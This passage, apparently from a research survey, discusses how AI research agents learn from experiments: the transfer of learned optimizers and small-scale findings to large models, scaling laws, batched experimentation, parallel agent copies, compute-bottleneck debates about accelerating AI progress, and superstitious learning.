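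*Celo* (2025) cut meta-training to 24 GPU-hours, but its optimizer did not work well on large models. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, suggest that this was because it also learned a schedule for the size of its steps. Their own optimizer learns only the pattern of changes across the weights. In its simplest form, it calculates

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{u_t}{\operatorname{rms}(u_t)},$$

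where $u_t$ is the small network's output, $\operatorname{rms}(u_t)$ is the typical size of the numbers in it, and the user chooses the step size $\eta$.

Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. The full version then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a task about a million times larger, and did better than VeLO and a tuned AdamW. VeLO's meta-training had used over half a million times as many chip-hours, though on different chips. This is strong evidence that a well-chosen design can matter more for transfer than the amount of experience.

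Variety in the practice tasks also mattered. Moudgil and colleagues increased it by randomly rescaling the weights of the practice networks. Without the rescaling, the validation loss on a small language model was 4.417 instead of 3.812.

The improvement requires retuning the step size for each new task. The full version also uses a processing step from Muon, and AdamW for some of the weights. On a language model with 124 million weights, its best variant finished with a loss of 3.3559, essentially tied with the 3.3564 of Muon, a good hand-designed optimizer.

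More recent work has not solved the problem with model size. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) reports that its optimizers, also meta-trained on four tiny image tasks, transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) meta-trains an optimizer on four networks with fewer than 10,000 weights each and tests it on language, image and graph models. The tests compare this optimizer with others at their default settings, so they don't show how it would perform against well-tuned ones.

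### How far the comparison with research agents goes

Like VeLO, research agents mostly practise on small models and short training runs, because these take little enough compute to repeat. VeLO's record suggests that success on more small tasks would be weak evidence that an agent's lessons hold for large ones. Celo2's record suggests separating lessons that may be general from settings that need to be measured again each time. For example, an agent could remember that a certain optimizer tends to help and still test its learning rate on every new model.

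A language model agent can read a description of a new problem and judge whether an old lesson applies, as Claude did when it predicted results on Nanochat from records of other settings. VeLO, by contrast, receives only numbers such as gradients and losses, so it can't look up whether a model is of a kind it has never trained. Reading the description should reduce negative transfer but won't prevent it. Claude Opus 4.7 could read its task and still spent six rounds on caching that didn't help.

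Agents also have much less experience to learn from. Each update to VeLO used results from at least 10,000 tasks, while the whole LM2LM study used 200 real runs to train its proposer. A tuner chooses from a fixed list of settings, but an agent can propose almost any change to a program, so the agent's records cover a much smaller share of what it might try. It can partly compensate with what it already knows from text, which HyperBO and VeLO could not use.

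## Whether small-scale findings hold for large models

Research agents learn mainly from small models, because they have enough compute for thousands of small training runs but very few large ones. If the training data grows in step with the model, the compute needed for a run grows with the square of the model's size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. The learned optimizer VeLO fell behind other optimizers on models much larger than the ones it was trained on. If the best method depends on model size, research agents will also learn to prefer the wrong methods for large models.

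Whether small-scale findings hold for large models also affects how much automated research could speed up AI progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares two economic models. In the first, extra research labour can largely make up for a shortage of computing. In the second, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and extra labour hardly helps. The paper's estimates come from a small sample, and according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), it is unclear whether experiments need to grow this way.

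### Scaling laws and crossing curves

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's loss falls as its size, training data or computing grows. The most widely used one is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the amount of training text. $E$ is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain even with unlimited size and data. Researchers estimate the constants by training models of several sizes. If a laboratory divides its computing $C$ between size and data in the best way, the formula reduces to

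$$L(C) = E + \frac{k}{C^{\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

A low $k$ gives a method good results in small runs, and a high $\gamma$ makes it improve faster as computing grows.

Suppose an agent compares two training methods, X and Y, and $C$ counts computing in units of one small run:

$$L_X = 2 + \frac{1.5}{C^{0.10}}, \qquad L_Y = 2 + \frac{1.6}{C^{0.12}}.$$

| Computing | Loss with X | Loss with Y | Better method |
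|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.500 | 3.600 | X |
| 10 | 3.191 | 3.214 | X |
| 100 | 2.946 | 2.921 | Y |
| 10,000 | 2.597 | 2.530 | Y |

The curves cross at about 25 units. A laboratory that chose X after the small test would need 3.3 times as much computing to match Y's result at 10,000 units. Repeating the small test would only make the agent more confident in X.

The ranking flips if the method that starts behind gains more from the larger scale than the other method does, by a margin greater than its initial deficit. Here Y starts 0.100 behind X and gains 0.167 more. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) uses this condition to explain a real reversal in an experiment on how often to repeat a limited set of text derived from Wikipedia. With 35 million weights, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24, but with 80 million weights, 24 repetitions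 gave the lower loss, by 0.139 nats.

Human researchers have made similar mistakes. Lourie and colleagues recount that an influential 2020 scaling law implied developers should increase model size much faster than training data, and early language models were trained on too little data as a result. A 2022 study found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced much of the disagreement to choices that mainly affect small models, such as how long to spend raising the learning rate at the start of training.

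### Learning rates for wider networks

The best learning rate usually changes with a network's width. For one simple image network in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), it shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. An agent that reused the narrow network's best rate on the wide one would get very poor results.

*Tensor Programs V* addresses this problem with a set of rules called µP (maximal update parametrization). Each output of a layer is a sum over its inputs. A training step changes the terms of that sum in correlated ways, so the total change grows with the number of inputs. To keep the total change steady, µP makes the learning rate for hidden layers trained with Adam inversely proportional to their width. Thérien and colleagues scaled the updates of their learned optimizer in much the same way. µP also adjusts the output layer's learning rate and starting weights.

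The researchers tuned settings on a model of 40 million weights, used them to train a model of 6.7 billion, and beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took only 7% as much compute as training the large model. This is good evidence that some lessons can carry across a 170-fold difference in size. But µP doesn't cover settings meant to prevent memorisation, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The best settings may also change with the data.

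There is some doubt about why µP works. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that its assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, they credit weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. However, *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that some set-ups transfer well without weight decay, and that weight decay alone doesn't stabilize unstable ones. An agent could apply a rule like µP successfully while misunderstanding why it works, and that misunderstanding might mislead the agent when the set-up changes.

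### Rankings of training data

µP predicts how one setting should change with size. A different test is whether small models can pick the better of two options. For *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, with 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights. They then checked how often the better collection for a small model was also better for the largest.

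Models with 150 million weights predicted the winner in about 80% of pairs, using roughly 2% of the computing needed for the full-size runs. An agent could therefore learn a lot about data from small models. Some of the errors in the other 20% of pairs may reflect noise, since repeated runs of the largest model could differ by as much as 2 percentage points in accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several sizes, and none predicted better than a single small size with the same amount of computing.

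How well small models predicted large-model performance depended heavily on the test. They predicted it well on easy science questions, but for one set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were little better than chance until the models were nearly full size. On two coding tests, small models failed so often that their accuracy gave almost no information about the data. Measuring instead the probability they gave to the correct answer raised the share of correct predictions to about 80%, but the same change did not help on two maths tests.

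Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found another source of error. Small changes to the learning rate could reverse the ranking of two datasets, even for models of the same size. For a single training step with learning rate $\eta$, the change in validation loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g.$$

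Here $g$ is the gradient from the training data, $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient from the validation data, and $H$ describes how the validation gradient changes as the weights move. The first term measures how well the training data suits the validation data. When $\eta$ is larger, the second term can outweigh the first and reverse the ranking.

Training the small models with a learning rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.0003 made them worse but made comparisons between datasets more reliable. Across 23 datasets, the rank correlation between a model with 125 million weights and a separately tuned one with a billion rose above 0.95. The change takes no extra compute, but it depends on knowing that the low learning rate will be used only to compare data, because an agent rewarded for reducing the small model's loss would learn to avoid it.

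### Optimizers that lose their lead

The optimizer AdamW adjusts each weight separately, while newer ones such as Muon treat a layer's weights as a matrix. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. It measured speed-up as the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needs.

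Many earlier papers had claimed speed-ups of about 2×, often because they compared the new optimizer with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in one widely copied recipe made AdamW twice as fast. With careful tuning, the best speed-up was 1.4× for the smallest models and only about 1.1× for the largest. A scaling law fitted to these results predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights, though the study included no model that large.

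Later studies suggest much of this decline is avoidable. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used µP for the learning rate and reduced weight decay in proportion to width. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) replaced weight decay with Hyperball, which fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update.

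| Muon with | Speed-up over AdamW, small model | Speed-up over AdamW, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Settings predicted from smaller models (Wen, Hall and colleagues) | 1.3–1.4× at 0.1 billion | about 1.1× at 1.2 billion |
| µP and scaled weight decay (Qiu and colleagues) | about 1.4× at 0.19 billion | about 1.4× at 1.4 billion |
| A scaling rule that suits AdamW (Qiu and colleagues) | about 1.4× at 0.19 billion | below 1.1× at 1.4 billion |
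| Hyperball (Wen, Dang and colleagues) | – | 1.2–1.3× at 1.2 billion |

The third row differs from the second only in how the learning rate and weight decay change with size, yet most of the advantage disappears. So a record that "Muon's lead shrinks with size" may partly reflect the rule for scaling those settings. Wen, Hall and colleagues checked their predicted settings at 1.2 billion weights and found them nearly optimal, but the check they describe was for AdamW.

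In the only result for a much larger model, one with 8 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. This is encouraging, but it was a single comparison with hand-chosen settings, and it doesn't show how Muon would do without Hyperball. LM2LM's proposer learned to favour an optimizer like Muon for one family of small models. For that lesson to help with large models, the agent would also have to learn how to scale the settings.

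### Large gains that small tests can miss

Some improvements become more valuable as models get larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most improvements individually reduced the computing needed by a factor of less than 2, and all of them together by a factor of less than 10.

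The individual gains also overlapped. Multiplying them gave a predicted total of 21.7× over an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, but the measured total was 7.9×. An agent that multiplied gains from separate experiment records would overestimate the total in the same way.

The gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets, the gain was 352×. Correcting the 2020 rule for balancing model size and data added another 3.7×. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360×, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

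The multipliers are uncertain because the transformers tested had only 1.6 to 29 million weights, and small errors in the fitted curves grow large when extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the fitted exponents by 25%, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

A modern transformer and one without the main improvements made since 2017 scaled almost identically, so small tests would have measured the value of those improvements fairly well. But a research agent might discard a new architecture that would be as big an advance as the transformer was, because it looks only modestly better, or even worse, in a small test.

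*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because their computing budgets were growing. If so, the pattern comes partly from what researchers were looking for, and agents that practise only on small models could end up with methods that work best on small models.

### Small models need more tuning

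Lourie and colleagues are more optimistic about small experiments. They found that scaling laws hold for models with as few as 4 million weights, but only after thorough tuning. When they tried 4 random combinations of hyperparameters at each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

Small models are harder to tune because fewer settings work well. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would have a 28% chance of finding a near-best combination for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one. An agent that tries each idea with only a few settings may mistake lucky tuning for a better idea.

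Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on an old question about transformers, whether normalisation layers should come before or after each main step of the network. The field took nearly three years to settle on "before". Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with models of at most 134 million weights, using about as much compute as five runs of a billion-weight model. The test would be more convincing if they hadn't known the answer in advance. The extrapolation was also fragile, because the fitted curves predicted that "before" would stay ahead if both designs had the same irreducible error, but that "after" would eventually win if each had its own.

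### Lessons that agents carried to larger models

A few studies have tested agents' findings on larger models. In Karpathy's two-day run of autoresearch, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Fortune reports that the improvements together cut the training time of a larger model by 11%, though that model was still fairly small. In *AutoData* (2026), an agent spent a few hundred steps searching for ways to select training text, using a small version of GPT-2. Its methods beat those designed by people, and the advantage carried over to several other model sizes.

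The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) did less well. On an image model with 5.8 million weights, it found that removing mixup, a technique that trains the model on blends of two images, raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points. On a model with 22 million weights, using mixup raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The larger model's task also had 100 kinds of image instead of 10, so model size may not have caused the reversal. But the agent kept its old settings without noticing that the conditions had changed, and a person had to tell it to retest them.

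Agents can learn how the best settings change with scale. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) trained an agent to use small-scale experiments to choose settings for large-scale ones. Before training, the agent justified its choices with vague references to earlier good results. Afterwards, it reasoned that larger models need lower learning rates, while more training text allows slightly higher ones. Such rules are more useful than remembered settings, but an agent still has to find out where they stop working.

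### What checking costs

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* recommends retesting the most important findings when the model or dataset changes. This is the least demanding precaution, since an experiment record already includes both, and it takes almost no computing until a retest is due.

Testing at several sizes takes more compute, but an agent doesn't have to repeat every test at each size. Wen, Hall and colleagues first tuned all the hyperparameters on models with up to about 500 million weights. They then retuned only those whose best values had changed with size or the amount of data. AdamW had four of these, including the learning rate and batch size, and Muon had only the learning rate. They then fitted a curve to predict the best values at 1.2 billion weights.

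Fitting a curve to the losses is cheap once the runs exist, but a small error in predicted loss can hide a large difference in computing. If loss falls as $C^{-\gamma}$, then

$$\frac{\Delta C}{C} \approx -\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\frac{\Delta L}{L}.$$

Qiu and colleagues note that $\gamma$ may be as low as 0.05 for language models, so a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that predicted the losses of expensive runs with an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of the standard formula's error. Even a 0.60% error in loss could correspond to about 12% in compute, which is more than Muon's advantage at 1.2 billion weights in the first study. Errors that affect both methods equally would matter less when comparing them.

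Large calibration runs avoid extrapolation but use up compute quickly. Suppose an agent has enough compute for 10,240 runs with 34 million weights and sets aside 10% of it for checks. That 10% is enough for 64 runs with 134 million weights but only one with a billion, and one run can't compare two methods. Medium-sized runs are therefore better for learning which kinds of finding change with size, and a laboratory can save the largest runs for a final choice between a few candidates.

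The agent should use most of these checks on new architectures, optimizers and methods that limit memorisation, since small tests have given misleading results for all three. Changes to single components, such as the activation function (the simple calculation each unit applies to its input), seem to need less checking. If the agent changes the training data, it should test what the larger model can do as well as measure its loss. Lourie and colleagues point out that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities only if they trained on the same data.

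## How fast experience can accumulate

How fast an agent learns from its own research depends on how many experiments it runs per day, how many rounds of learning it completes per day, and how much it learns from each experiment. In each round, the agent chooses a batch of experiments, waits for the results and uses them to choose the next batch. Extra copies of the agent, with extra chips, can run more experiments per day, but they can't shorten the serial latency, which is the wait before a result can inform the next decision. How much the agent learns from an experiment depends on how noisy the results are and how well it designed the experiment.

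### The cost and waiting time of published runs

The cost estimate in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* for training a proposer entirely on real runs assumes 100 weight updates, 32 research states per update and 8 ideas per state, which makes 25,600 experiments. At 45 GPU-hours each on Nvidia's B200 chip, they would take

$$25{,}600 \times 45 = 1{,}152{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours},$$

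or $16.4 million at the paper's price of $14.208 per GPU-hour.

That figure is probably too high, because 45 GPU-hours is the time needed to train a model with 486 million weights, and many of the study's models were smaller. The researchers collected 300 real records for about $200 each. At that price, 25,600 experiments would cost $5.1 million, still about 90 times the total cost of LM2LM, which relied mostly on predicted rewards.

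The waiting time would be more manageable, because all 256 experiments for one update can run at once. With eight chips per experiment, a 45-GPU-hour run takes about 5.6 hours, so a laboratory with 2,048 chips could finish 100 updates in a little over three weeks.

Si and colleagues did run every idea. Their pre-training experiments used at most

$$128 \text{ ideas} \times 8 \text{ GPUs} \times \tfrac{25}{60} \text{ hours} \times 68 \text{ rounds} \approx 29{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours},$$

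or about $87,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. The true figure is lower because some ideas failed. The 68 rounds needed at least 28 hours of waiting, plus time to write code and update the weights. With only eight GPUs, the same runs would have taken about 151 days. More than 1,024 GPUs would have allowed more ideas per round, but the 28 hours would have stayed the same.

### When each experiment takes a month

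Short runs like these suit small models. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, training runs for leading models can take three months or more. The table assumes that each copy runs one experiment at a time and that all copies learn from the results immediately.

| Length of each run | Rounds per year | Experiments per year with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | about 21,000 | 21 million |
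| 1 day | 365 | 365,000 |
| 1 month | 12 | 12,000 |
| 3 months | 4 | 4,000 |

With month-long runs, a thousand copies of an agent would produce 12,000 results a year but have only about twelve chances to change their approach based on the results. If each run used 1,024 GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour, one round of a thousand runs would cost about $2.2 billion.

A laboratory can shorten the wait for results by stopping weak runs early, making training more efficient, or improving an existing model instead of training a new one. It can also run quick experiments while the slow ones continue. Nobody knows how much time these methods can save.

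*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time needed to go once round the loop of AI improving AI the "generation time". *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) analyses a simple model in which each improvement helps research only after a fixed delay $D$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A(t)^{1-\beta}\,\bigl(kA(t-D)\bigr)^{\lambda}.$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software, $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, $\lambda$ measures how strongly progress responds to more research labour, and $c$ and $k$ are constants. Without the delay, the model predicts infinite progress in a finite time whenever $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1. Any delay in getting results rules that out, but progress still accelerates. In the long run, the logarithm of $A$ grows by a factor of $r$ in each delay period $D$. With $r = 1.4$ and a three-month delay, the logarithm would almost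 quadruple every year.

### Learning in a few large batches

Twelve rounds a year may be less of a handicap than it sounds. The theory comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among $K$ options with unknown average rewards. Its regret after $T$ trials is the reward it lost by not always choosing the best option:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^\star - \mu^{(\pi_t)}\right),$$

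where $\mu^\star$ is the best option's average reward and $\mu^{(\pi_t)}$ is the average reward of the option chosen in trial $t$. In the batched version, the learner sees results only at the end of each of $M$ batches. *Batched bandit problems* (2015), which solved the case of two options, connects the problem to clinical trials, where doctors treat patients in groups.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, study a simple method for any number of options. In each batch, the learner tries all the remaining options equally often and then drops any that are clearly worse. In the last batch, it uses only the option that looks best. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the expected regret is at most

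$$\sqrt{K}\;T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})}.$$

The table shows how this limit changes with the number of batches for 10,000 trials, leaving out the logarithmic factors.

| Batches | Exponent of $T$ | Regret compared with learning after every trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 100 times |
| 2 | 0.667 | 4.6 times |
| 3 | 0.571 | 1.9 times |
| 4 | 0.533 | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 0.516 | 1.2 times |

With three batches, the learner would use about 190 trials in the first, 2,500 in the second and 7,300 in the third. A small first batch is enough to eliminate the worst options, and the later batches distinguish between options that perform similarly. Gao and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better with the same number of batches, even if it chooses their sizes as it goes.

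These limits cover the worst case. On easier problems, where one option is clearly better than the others, a learner needs more batches to match the best possible regret. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a method whose regret on such problems is about $T^{1/M}$ times that of fully sequential learning, ignoring constants, where $T$ is the total number of runs and $M$ is the number of batches. For a thousand copies over a year, that factor is about 2.2 with month-long runs and 8 with three-month runs.

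The theorem by Gao and colleagues assumes that the options are fixed and known in advance, that each option's rewards are independent draws from one normal distribution, and that the learner knows the total number of trials. Open-ended research can violate all these assumptions. There are far too many possible experiments to try each one even once. Adopting an improvement changes the reference recipe, and with it the gain from every other change. Most importantly, a result can suggest an experiment that nobody had thought of, so the agent could not have included it in an earlier batch. Research is easier in one respect, because an agent can learn about one option from experiments on similar ones, which the theorem doesn't allow for.

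Suppose a discovery takes 20 steps, and each step depends on the previous result. If each step requires a month-long run, the discovery takes 20 months. If the agent can list ten possibilities for each step in advance, a thousand copies can test every combination of the next three steps at once. But a million copies could cover only six steps, because each further step needs ten times as many copies. Parallel work therefore helps much more with choosing among known options than with following a long chain of discoveries.

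### How copies share experience

Copies of an agent can share what they learn through a common log of experiments. They can also pool experience more directly than human researchers can, by merging weight updates. The laboratory averages the changes computed from all the copies' results and gives every copy the new weights. In Si and colleagues' training, results from up to 128 ideas contributed to each update.

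Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, expects automated researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same weights and context and read each other's code and logs, without years of training. Li and colleagues found that two different models each did better with their own lessons than with the other's, a problem that copies of the same model avoid.

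The disadvantage is that identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. If $N$ copies estimate the same thing and the correlation between any two copies' errors is $c$, then averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)c}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten. Trammell makes a similar point with physicists: a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects laboratories to make copies more varied eventually, through fine-tuning and continual learning.

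Copies with the same habits also propose the same experiments. The diversity collapse in Si and colleagues' pre-training run, for example, left most of the GPUs testing the same two changes. Even without shared habits, 100 copies each picking at random from 100 equally good ideas would try only about 63 of them. A central scheduler could prevent this duplication by assigning a different idea to each copy.

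In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories worked in parallel and shared their finished papers. Together they produced 120 papers and reached 79.8% accuracy on their benchmark, compared with 78.2% for a single laboratory that produced 40. They reached the same levels of accuracy sooner than the single laboratory, but some of their experiments overlapped because they couldn't see each other's intermediate results. Tripling the number of papers added only 1.6 percentage points, though further gains may also have been harder at that level of accuracy.

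### The penalty for parallel work

Economists often model duplicated effort by making the rate of progress proportional to $L^\lambda$, where $L$ is research labour and $\lambda$ is below 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses $\lambda = 3/4$, following earlier work on the whole economy. At that value, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 178 times as fast, compared with about 32 times as fast if $\lambda$ were $1/2$.

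The right value for AI research is very uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* averages published estimates from three areas of AI research and gets 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, which is hard to believe of people or copies working at the same time. The estimates measure labour by the number of published authors and come from years when computing was also growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from better hardware.

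Trammell objects to any constant exponent because it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would need several rounds of designing and testing. He argues that the tools for dividing and combining work limit how many researchers can be useful at once. This limit never matters if those tools improve as fast as research effort grows, but if they improve more slowly, AI progress may accelerate less or settle at a steady rate.

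### Learning more from each experiment

Noise determines how many runs an agent needs to tell whether one recipe is better than another. If repeated runs of a recipe vary with standard deviation $s$ and the agent runs each of two recipes $n$ times, the standard error of the difference between their averages is $s\sqrt{2/n}$. The agent needs eight runs of each recipe for a gain of $s$ to be twice the standard error, and 32 of each for a gain half that size. The repeats can all run at once, so noise increases the computing needed but not the waiting time.

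An agent can also spend more time thinking about which experiment to run and what its result means. Jaffe and Sherburn measure a researcher's efficiency with the compute multiplier, which is the experimental compute a reference expert needs to reach a given score divided by the amount the researcher needs. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5 rose as the model reasoned more. The version that reasoned most was 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute as the standard version at its highest setting, though the 95% interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18.

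The extra reasoning raised the total cost by 53%. Using 38% more computing for experiments would probably have cost less, since experiments are only part of the total. Extra reasoning therefore makes the most sense when a laboratory is short of chips for experiments or the experiments take a long time.

### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Whether better thinking can keep replacing experiments is the main issue in a wider dispute about automated AI research. If a laboratory adds agents but no chips, each agent can run fewer experiments. Economists often describe the trade-off with the formula

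$$F = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},$$

where $F$ is the pace of research, $K$ is experimental computing, $L$ is research labour, and $\alpha$ sets their relative importance. The value of $\rho$ measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is negative, research has a maximum speed that no amount of labour can exceed. The table gives that speed as a multiple of today's when computing is fixed and $\alpha = 0.5$.

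| $\rho$ | Maximum speed |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | about 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 or higher | No maximum |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to an argument by the research group Epoch AI, which used a $\rho$ of about −0.4 from American manufacturing as an example. At that value, computing power would soon limit progress driven by software alone. Forethought replies that such estimates cover small changes in the number of workers, while automation could multiply research labour by thousands or more and make it smarter and faster. It considers a maximum speed-up of less than 10 times implausible and thinks $\rho$ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. These are reasonable objections to using a number from manufacturing, but Forethought's own range rests mainly on judgment and conversations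 with AI researchers.

Forethought also argues that more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. The usual objection is that the largest training runs grow too, so the number of experiments close to that size stays fixed. Forethought replies that this number fell over the previous decade without slowing algorithmic progress. That is fairly good evidence that the number doesn't strictly limit progress, but total computing power grew rapidly in those years and may have helped in other ways.

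In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily AI companies can substitute between computing and labor. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to see how much more computing per employee the companies used as computing became cheaper relative to wages. This gives the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, and a value below 1 means that computing is a bottleneck. They estimated 2.58 when they counted all research computing, and −0.10 when they counted only experiments close to the size of the largest models. The model doesn't allow negative values, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would be the strongest possible bottleneck.

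The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most of the companies, so they assumed that it was always one third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. An estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* implies that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs that year. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research computing. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed over time, both elasticities could be wrong.

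Other estimates also depend on how they treat computing. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated $r$, the ratio in the delay model above, at between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, though two of the three 90% intervals extended below 1. When they allowed for compute bottlenecks and gave computing about two thirds of the weight, $r$ fell about threefold, to below 1, which is too low for progress to keep accelerating without more chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress depends on investment in computing, so their model shows what a bottleneck would do but can't be evidence that one exists.

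So far, AI has sped up AI development only modestly. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineers at AI companies 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments need computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Its rough estimate for recent models is 9%, with signs that the effect is growing.

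Improving research judgment could ease the compute bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments to large models. A fixed factor doesn't remove the bottleneck, even if it is large. But if agents kept getting better at extrapolating, they would need fewer large runs for each lesson and would gain useful experience faster on the same chips.

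Several experiments could narrow the disagreement. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly assigned computing budgets, which would show directly how much progress depends on computing. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed amount of time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Researchers could then see when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work and whether better coordination lets more of them contribute.

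## False lessons from noisy experiments

More experiments help an agent only if it draws the right lessons from them. An agent can record every result accurately, repeat whatever worked, and still reach false conclusions. Long before research agents existed, researchers who study animals and companies described several ways this happens.

### Superstitious learning

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals (every 15 seconds, according to Staddon and Simmelhag, 1971), whatever they were doing. Nearly every bird developed a ritual. One kept turning counter-clockwise. Skinner argued that food strengthens whatever behaviour it follows, even if the behaviour didn't cause the food to arrive. A bird that happens to be turning when food arrives will turn more often, so it is more likely to be turning the next time food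 arrives.

Psychologists dispute this account of the pigeons. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe a rival explanation from Staddon and Simmelhag, in which the birds respond to signs of coming food much as they respond to food itself. But the mechanism Skinner proposed can still mislead a research agent. Reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to repeat an idea that scored well, even if the score came from a lucky random seed.

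*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) defines superstitious learning as a compelling experience of learning in which the learner is wrong about how actions and outcomes are connected. It often happens when success hardly depends on the action. A company that succeeds whatever it does becomes committed to the first thing it tried, while one that always fails keeps changing its methods without finding a better one. A target that closely follows recent performance has a similar effect, because beating it is then almost a matter of chance. An agent has this problem when its recipe has stopped improving but it still compares every new run with its latest score.

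### Competency traps

A learner can also go wrong when its results contain no noise. Levitt and March describe a competency trap, in which a company gets good results with an inferior method and keeps using it, so it never practises a superior method enough to make that method worth using.

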